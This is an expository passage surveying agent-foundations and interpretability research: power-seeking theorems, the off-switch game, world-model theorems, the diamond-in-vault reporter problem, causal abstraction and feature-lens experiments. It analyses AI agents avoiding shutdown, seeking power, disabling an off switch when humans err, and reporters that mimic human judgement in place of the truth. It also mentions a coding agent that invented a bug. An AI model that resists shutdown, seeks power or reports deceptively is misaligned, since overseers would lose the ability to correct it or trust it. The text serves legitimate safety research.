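In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what an optimal agent would usually do if we didn't know its goal. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

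Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right. If it goes left, somebody switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle in either of two final states, B or C. The agent's objective is to maximise its average reward over the long run, so only the final state matters. If we draw the rewards for being off, B and C independently from the same continuous distribution, each has a 1/3 chance of being the highest. Going right is therefore optimal with probability 2/3. With k final states on the right, the probability is k/(k + 1), or 99% for k = 99.

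The argument also works without random draws. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and only two of those give the 5 to the "off" state. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among the possible assignments. They prove that, in any environment with the right symmetries, the branch with more options gets at least as many votes as the other. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

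They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two final states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such draws.

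The theorem covers only optimal agents, and real agents are rarely optimal, but in the example this makes little difference. Suppose the agent accepts any outcome within ε of the best one, and chooses to be switched off whenever that rule allows it. With the same evenly spread rewards, it is switched off with probability at most 1/3 + ε. At ε = 0.01, it still goes right about 66% of the time. The example therefore meets Laymon's condition that an agent's behaviour should approach the ideal agent's behaviour as the agent itself gets closer to the ideal.

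The assumptions about reward are harder to defend. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and if they pick one of the two assignments that favour being off, the other four don't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. A result of this kind also doesn't apply to many choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, since one might bring more money and another more computing power. The paper argues that such results predict more about agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

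### What training does with a reward

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the result. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does.

If a network is rewarded for winning a game, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation led to the win. That computation might represent the reward and select actions to obtain it, or it might be a collection of habits that happen to win. The theorem is about a policy that is optimal for a given reward function, and training on that reward is not guaranteed to produce such a policy.

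*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents be optimal. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as which outcomes its goal favours, can switch its choice from one set of options to another. If more of these changes switch the choice to the larger set than away from it, the procedure will choose the larger set for most parameter settings. This result covers agents that settle for a good-enough outcome as well as ones that maximise. But to apply it to a network, somebody still has to identify the parameters and explain why training should be about equally likely to produce each setting.

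Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply this link. They separate the states an agent visited in training from those it never visited. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. These functions can disagree completely about unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one goal, drawn at random from this set. The agent then arrives in an unfamiliar state where one of its actions shuts it down. The proof goes as follows:

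1. Take a goal in the set for which shutting down is the best choice.
2. Pick another unvisited state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and swap its reward with that of the shutdown state.
3. The swap changes nothing about the states visited in training, so the new goal is also in the set.
4. The new goal favours staying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward again and again.

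With n suitable states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This is 2/3 for n = 2 and 90% for n = 9. The agent also has to give enough weight to future reward. For a state ten steps away to count, the discount factor γ has to be above about 0.82, assuming that the agent can stay in that state once it arrives.

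The random draw is the weakest assumption, and one of Krakovna and Kramar's own examples suggests that it is wrong. In a video game called CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and went to the end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training, but so do countless goals that give arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar positions. A random draw would nearly always have picked one of those, and the agents would have headed somewhere arbitrary instead of extending a simple pattern from training.

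A network that has learned to accept shutdown in many familiar situations might also accept it in unfamiliar ones, or it might extend some other pattern that leads it to resist. We can't determine which by counting reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw of a reward function among the simplifications they would like later work to relax, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal and that it can't return to any familiar state. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses their theorem and its predecessors in a critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

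### An agent that lets people switch it off

A rational agent can also have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has one possible action, whose value to the human is U. The robot can:

- take the action at once, bypassing the human;
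- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either permits it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns 70% probability to U = 10 and 30% to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the human knows U and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she blocks the action whenever it would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

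If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is more than 4 only if e is below 30%. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 99% sure should wait only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were wrong on 42% of questions after a debate. If the human were wrong that often, a robot would do better to ignore her whenever it was more than 58% sure.

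Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should drive there safely, and nobody would want it to offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot is completely certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

They also analyse a "noisily rational" human, who permits the action with probability

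π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, she permits an action worth −0.1 about 48% of the time, but one worth −5 only 0.7% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision depends on U. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. So the robot keeps its off switch only while its uncertainty outweighs the human's unreliability.

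This is a generous model of human error, because nearly all the mistakes are about things that hardly matter. It leaves out the person who approves a disastrous plan because it is well presented, and systematic errors of that sort were the main worry about judges in debate. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot likewise can't always count on the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot signals about her preferences, and the robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. The paper reaches much the same conclusion, that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but must be uncertain to leave it alone if she is less rational. This doesn't establish that uncertainty is enough.

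A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. With another source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

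For trained networks, the theorem's assumptions about the robot may be a bigger problem than the human's rationality. In the game, the robot's goal is to serve the human's interests, and it has a specified probability distribution over what they are. A developer training a language model can't directly set σ or the goal. The theorem seems more useful as advice about what to try to build than as a prediction about existing networks.

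### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a general agent must contain a model of its surroundings. They assume only that the agent is good at achieving many goals, not that it has a utility function, a prior or a planning method. Their result is close to the opposite of what the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in the 1980s and 1990s. He held that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to what it senses without representing its surroundings.

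The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

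Richens and colleagues then recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. In a simplified version of their method, an observer offers the agent two goals for the next 100 pulls: the door opens at most 50 times, or it opens more than 50 times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. The observer then repeats the offer with thresholds of 60, 70 and 80. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 70, the observer can infer that the door opens on about 70% of pulls.

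If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for n = 11, 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.0075 for n = 10,001. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.022 for n = 10,001. In this sense, any agent trained to achieve long sequences of goals must have a policy that encodes how the environment works.

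The guarantee is much less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, then for n = 101 and δ = 10% the error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about a failure that happens once in a thousand tries, which is a problem for using its world model to predict accidents. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needn't encode any of these probabilities.

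They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 transition probabilities. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce better agents, and repeated the training ten times. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in a very small world.

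The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to work out the probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan, or where in a network the information might be, which is a question about activations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The word "model" also caused confusion over Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator has a deterministic policy. Such a policy could take the same action in every state, so it need not model the system.

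### Does a language-model agent qualify?

Consider a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and issuing commands. It fits the assumptions of the world-model theorem badly:

| Assumption | Language-model agent on a computer |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Probably true, but 100 yes-or-no facts already allow about 10³⁰ states |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | False once it has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file |
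| The probabilities don't change | False when websites, software or other users change |
| The agent sees the full state | False; it can't see other people's plans or most of what is on a remote server |
| The policy is deterministic | True only if the developer removes the randomness from word choice |
| Near-best success on every goal up to depth n | Unknown, and probably false for any large n |

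Some of these gaps may close. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to randomness. The gap in the last row is harder to close, even though it concerns behaviour. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at a goal, δ is at most 10% for that goal, whatever the best possible agent could do. But an agent that succeeds on 45% of attempts could be close to the best possible or far below it. To find out which, the evaluator needs to know how the environment works, which is what she hoped to learn from the agent.

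Researchers already cite the theorem in work on language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes it to show that general-purpose agents need world models, and uses this to motivate training a language model to predict what an agent's environment will do next. Such training may well be useful, but the theorem doesn't imply that agents need a separate world model. It applies to today's agents only if they meet its assumptions, in which case their policies already encode one.

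A weaker conclusion still seems reasonable. A system that reliably completes long and varied tasks on a computer must encode a good deal about what its commands do, because it's hard to see how else it could succeed. We can't quantify the error in what it encodes, though we could for an agent that met the assumptions.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Richens and colleagues consider new goals in a familiar environment. Behaviour in a new environment is harder to predict, because it may depend on what the agent believes causes what. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much of this behaviour an observer can predict.

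Bellot and colleagues observe only behaviour, but they assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the observer can see the utility the agent receives, and that the model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. They don't claim that anything inside the system looks like this model. Even so, as-if utility maximisation is a strong assumption, and Richens and colleagues avoid axioms of rationality partly because current agents don't satisfy them.

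Bellot and colleagues illustrate their results with calculations about an invented medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Two in every five patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps one of those two, and B helps both. Each treatment also helps one of the other three patients. The AI has learned all of this correctly. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. B helped more of the earlier patients, so one might expect the AI to choose B.

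That doesn't follow. The AI might believe that, with the drug, B would help four patients in five and A only one, or that A would help four and B only two. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training, because nobody has seen how the other three in five respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

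For this simple case, their main theorem lets the observer rule out A exactly when

P_B(good pressure, helped) − P_A(good pressure, helped) − P(not good pressure) > 0

where P_A and P_B are the frequencies seen in training under each treatment. With the numbers above, this is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out A. If nine in ten patients had had good blood pressure in training, with the same success rates among them, it would be 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and she could. Training tells her about a new environment to the extent that the new conditions were already common in training.

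Looser assumptions widen the range. If the AI's model can be slightly wrong about the training environment, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55 in one calculation. If the AI instead pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one at least 90% of the time when a patient is measured as healthy, the limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value, and she learns nothing from the AI's behaviour in training. The same happens if the AI knows that something has changed but nobody can specify what.

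We also can't tell from the AI's behaviour whether it regards its own decisions as fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well had she belonged to another group. Whatever the AI has done, its decisions are fair by this test under some grounded model and quite unfair under others.

For a language-model agent, the most doubtful assumption is probably that its utility is observed. Developers know which rewards they gave in training, but not whether the network pursues anything that resembles them. The bounds are still useful as a warning, because they are already wide for an agent far more orderly than any real network. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the bounds.

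### The dispute over agent foundations

Defenders of this work argue first that it clarifies concepts. Some researchers had dismissed fears of power-seeking AI as anthropomorphism, assuming that a machine would seek power only if it had a human lust for it. Turner and colleagues define power without reference to such a drive, and trace the tendency to seek power to the structure of the environment. Their work can clarify the question even for readers who reject their assumptions about reward.

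The defenders also hope to learn from ideal agents what capable systems must be like, however developers build them. The world-model theorem is the best example so far. It implies that no agent will reliably achieve long sequences of goals in an environment that nobody can learn to predict. Turner and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is meant to move policies towards optimality, so results about optimal agents might become more relevant over time.

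Critics reply that a network has no separable beliefs, goals and decision rule, so a theorem about how these interact doesn't apply to it. They also doubt that we need to know what an ideal system would do to understand a real one. For example, hardly anyone knows what optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft looks like, but we can safely say that a program trained to play it won't take over the world.

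Part of the disagreement is about how advanced systems will reason. A programming agent might search all its available actions for the one most likely to get the software written, which could lead it to favour seizing more computers. Or training might have shaped it to read code, write code and run tests without searching more generally for ways to reach the goal. The theorems about optimal agents would be a good guide only to the first system. The world-model theorem applies to both if they perform well enough, so we can't use it to predict which one training will produce.

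Some also argue that goal-directedness depends partly on the observer. Bellot and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we attribute beliefs and goals to a system because this helps us predict it. A bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, whatever is going on in its head. But such descriptions are very easy to supply. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign a utility function and beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random. For example, if every outcome has the same utility, any behaviour is optimal.

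The observer also has to decide what counts as the system. A language model on its own predicts text, but the same model inside a program that runs it repeatedly and gives it tools may look like an agent pursuing a goal. The safety claim "This network wants to avoid shutdown" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the system, environments and possible goals it refers to.

That doesn't make every description equally good, since some predict better than others. But two descriptions can fit all the behaviour so far and still predict different behaviour in the next environment, as the two accounts of the medical AI do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has a similar problem. Even if an observer knows the environment and the agent is optimal, the observer can fully determine the reward function only by seeing what the agent does in more than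 one environment.

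## Can human concepts be found inside a trained network?

An agent's behaviour can be consistent with more than one goal, so many researchers look inside the network for something that corresponds to a human concept. If some of the network's activations represented "the diamond is in the vault", a developer could read them to find out whether the diamond is there, instead of inferring it from behaviour. The world-model theorem offers some hope of finding such representations, but it doesn't specify the terms in which an agent encodes its surroundings.

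### When the terms of a goal disappear

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose model of the world changes after a programmer writes its goal. The programmer might tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until its goal makes sense in the new model.

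His solution is to translate states. Let U give a value to each state of the old model, and let φ turn each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into probabilities over several. The agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)). To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a function ψ that translates in the other direction, and he wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. If T₀ and T₁ describe what an action leads to in the old and new models, then for every action

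T₁ ≈ ψ T₀ φ and T₀ ≈ φ T₁ ψ

Translating a state into the other model, predicting there and translating the result back should give roughly the same prediction as using the original model throughout. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

He tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best φ from ten runs of a search program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

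De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The two corridors were also nearly identical, and a programmer had written both out in full. De Blanc considers defining the goal by what the agent senses, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. But sensor readings are only a proxy for what the builder cares about, and the agent may manipulate them.

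Alignment researchers now call a closely related difficulty the pointers problem. People mostly care about things in their own model of the world, such as friends and diamonds, rather than patterns of light on a camera. A goal for an AI therefore has to point to whatever corresponds to those things in the AI's model. That model may contain no exact counterpart, and if the AI is a trained network, nobody has written the model down.

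### The reporter in the vault

Christiano and colleagues use the example of the diamond in the vault to turn this into a question about training. An AI controls the building's security devices. Its main component is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the later footage. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. It might find a plan that keeps thieves out, or one that replaces the diamond with a fake.

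To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor presumably has to infer that somebody will tamper with the camera, so that information should be somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, which shares that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can label the answers only in cases they understand. The hope is that a reporter trained on those cases will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

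For the analysis, they assume that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. Write s for the predictor's picture of what is going on, v for the video and a for the actions. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator computes T(s). If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, T finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
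- The human simulator computes H(v, a), the answer a person would give after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | What a person sees | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
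| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera perfectly | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people can label, so they get the same score in training. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistakes.

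A reporter can therefore answer every checkable question correctly without revealing what the predictor has inferred. Whether the human simulator fails also depends on the safety claim. It fully satisfies the claim that the network gives the answer an expert would reach from the same footage, and fails only if the claim is about where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues test possible fixes through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it would fail. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the results herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this viewer now gets the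 question wrong.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training might still give the predictor knowledge that people couldn't acquire with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues conclude that debate wouldn't solve this problem even if all its other difficulties were resolved.

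Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor produces the video last, and the human simulator needs that video, while the direct translator can use earlier results. So the developer penalises the reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation and for doing a lot of computation of its own. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen that later tears. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, whereas the simulator needs the later prediction of whether anybody will see the tear.

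In the counterexample, a very careful thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but he may or may not take it. A bad reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training might favour it over honest translation.

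These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Real predictors are messier than Bayes nets, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for worst-case failures. They were more hopeful about penalising computation time, if somebody could design training questions on which honest translation is clearly the quickest method. They were very unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in eliciting a model's latent knowledge.

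### Would an AI have our concepts?

Direct translation requires the AI's model to contain something that corresponds to our concepts. In a popular example of a mismatch, a human thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI thinks in terms of vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues think such a deep difference in physics is unlikely. They worry more about messy internal structures that nobody would recognise as concepts.

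The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects most human concepts to have counterparts inside a trained network. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world makes some summaries of it more useful for prediction than others. For example, you can predict how a gas will push a piston from its temperature and pressure, knowing almost nothing about the individual molecules. Any system that has to make such predictions with limited memory would find much the same summaries useful, and many of our words refer to them.

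Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traces most of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, to this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong enough, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit in the AI. Instructions, interpretability and any goal that mentions humans would then be unreliable, and Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10–20%.

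Yudkowsky has described the contents of such systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but in a reply under Wentworth's post he says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects a worse match for concepts to do with action, and a much worse one for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own make-up. He considers human values heavily reflective. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand", a category that an AI may have no use for if it never experiences anything like effort.

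Other readers questioned how sharp the distinction is. One offered marriage as a concept that isn't reflective, and another objected that after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, people disagree about whether the couple were ever married. A third argued that an AI that predicts people needs some representation of their values, much as knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. This seems plausible, though an AI could represent our values accurately without acting on them.

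If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, the concepts that describe human thought will be the hardest to find inside a network. A network might contain a close match for "diamond" but none for "the conclusion she would reach after weighing the evidence". But he also guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at any chosen target. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and that he mostly places his hopes elsewhere.

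### A test for algorithms

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network implements an algorithm that people can read. It pairs each step of the algorithm with part of the network's activations. If the pairing is right, changing a step should affect the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the paired activations affects the network's output.

For example, suppose a network receives four items and has to say whether the first pair matches in the same way as the second, so that the answer is "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The proposed algorithm works out L (is the first pair equal?) and R (is the second?), and then checks whether L and R agree. One trial goes like this:

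1. Take a base input such as A, A, B, B. L and R are both true, so the answer is "yes".
2. Take a second input such as A, C, B, D. L and R are both false, so the answer is again "yes".
3. In the algorithm, use L from the second input and R from the base input. They disagree, so the answer becomes "no".
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations that supposedly hold L with the ones from the second input. The network passes if it also answers "no".

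Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials that it passes. Most networks don't keep L in a few units of its own, so researchers convert a layer's activations h into new coordinates φ(h), swap some of these coordinates, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. The function φ, called the alignment map, usually has to be linear, which here means rotating or reflecting the coordinate axes.

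Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
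- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because each set of activations comes from only one input, φ can work like an enormous lookup table. It can identify the two inputs behind a swap, work out what the algorithm would answer, and pick activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. The network then passes every trial, but φ has done the algorithm's computation. Similarly, the human simulator can do the computation itself while appearing to read it from the network.

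The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from data. In a small three-layer network trained on the matching task, linear maps did much worse at the last layer than at the first two, while non-linear maps were almost perfect at all three. With a powerful enough map, even networks with random weights succeeded on more than 80% of trials. One of the three algorithms they tested scored around 50% with every type of map, which they attribute to their non-linear map being too small.

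They repeated the experiment with Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm uses the order of the names to choose which one to output. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, while those with 160 and 410 million did. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. A perfect match therefore can't show that a network uses the algorithm, because untrained networks can't do the task.

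One way to make such claims more informative is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so they too may do part of the task themselves. The restriction makes sense only if networks store the relevant information linearly, but there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways.

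The developer can also require the map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Testing on ordinary unseen examples was not strict enough, because the maps in their other experiments generalised to those. It would also make sense to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and distrust any map that does equally well there.

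A match that survives all this supports only the claim that, under swaps of this type, the network behaves like the algorithm in a certain share of cases. It doesn't rule out other algorithms. Sutter and colleagues cite a finding by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can align with the same network. This is a problem only if the algorithms predict different behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, one harmless case is where one algorithm might compute both L and R while another computes L and does the rest in a single step. A network could implement both because the second is just a less detailed description of the first.

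### Features and words

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions in the space of activations and rebuilds each activation by adding up just a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and try to name each one from the texts on which it is most active. Unlike causal abstraction, this method doesn't require a starting hypothesis about the algorithm.

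The list is normally much longer than the number of dimensions, so there can be several ways to rebuild the same activation. Take just two dimensions and three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1)

Both versions use two directions with positive amounts, so preferring short sums doesn't help us choose between them. A second autoencoder, trained from a different starting point, might not find the same features either. If a feature has a neat name, we can claim that its direction helps to rebuild the activations and is active on certain texts. To claim that the network uses the concept, we have to change the feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

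Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did many experiments of this sort on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They look for directions associated with words the model could say. At each position in a text, the model keeps a list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and updates. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change to h at position t would affect the final layer at position t′, which is the same position or a later one, and average this over 1,000 texts:

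J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Gurnee and colleagues rank the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later, by multiplying h by J_ℓ and then by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. They call this method the Jacobian lens. It needs no human labels, so training can't push it towards imitating human answers, as it can with the reporter in the vault example.

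The lens picks out a small part of the model's activity. Around 25 of its directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Only a small fraction of the features found by sparse autoencoders align with the lens's directions. The other features are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping.

When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

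The model seems to use the middle step before it has the answer, because swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the "ant" direction doesn't simply contain a bit of "6". Gurnee and colleagues also built a separate representation of each middle step without using the lens, and split it into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when they kept the lens directions fixed.

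This is good evidence that the model uses something like our concept of a spider to answer the question. A reading from the lens without a swap is much weaker evidence. When the model read passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. After a swap to "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So a concept can appear in the lens even when the model isn't using it for the task.

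A blank reading can also mislead, because the model may be tracking something the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers made no difference. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered correctly, numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap changed its answer.

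Another experiment has some bearing on Yudkowsky's doubts about values. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when somebody interrupted a task to ask, then tested it without interruptions. The test cases were reports by a coding agent that had invented a software bug. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model. The trained model's better behaviour therefore depended on directions associated with our words for honesty. This result doesn't establish that the model would draw the line between honest and dishonest where we would, especially in unfamiliar cases.

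### The global workspace comparison

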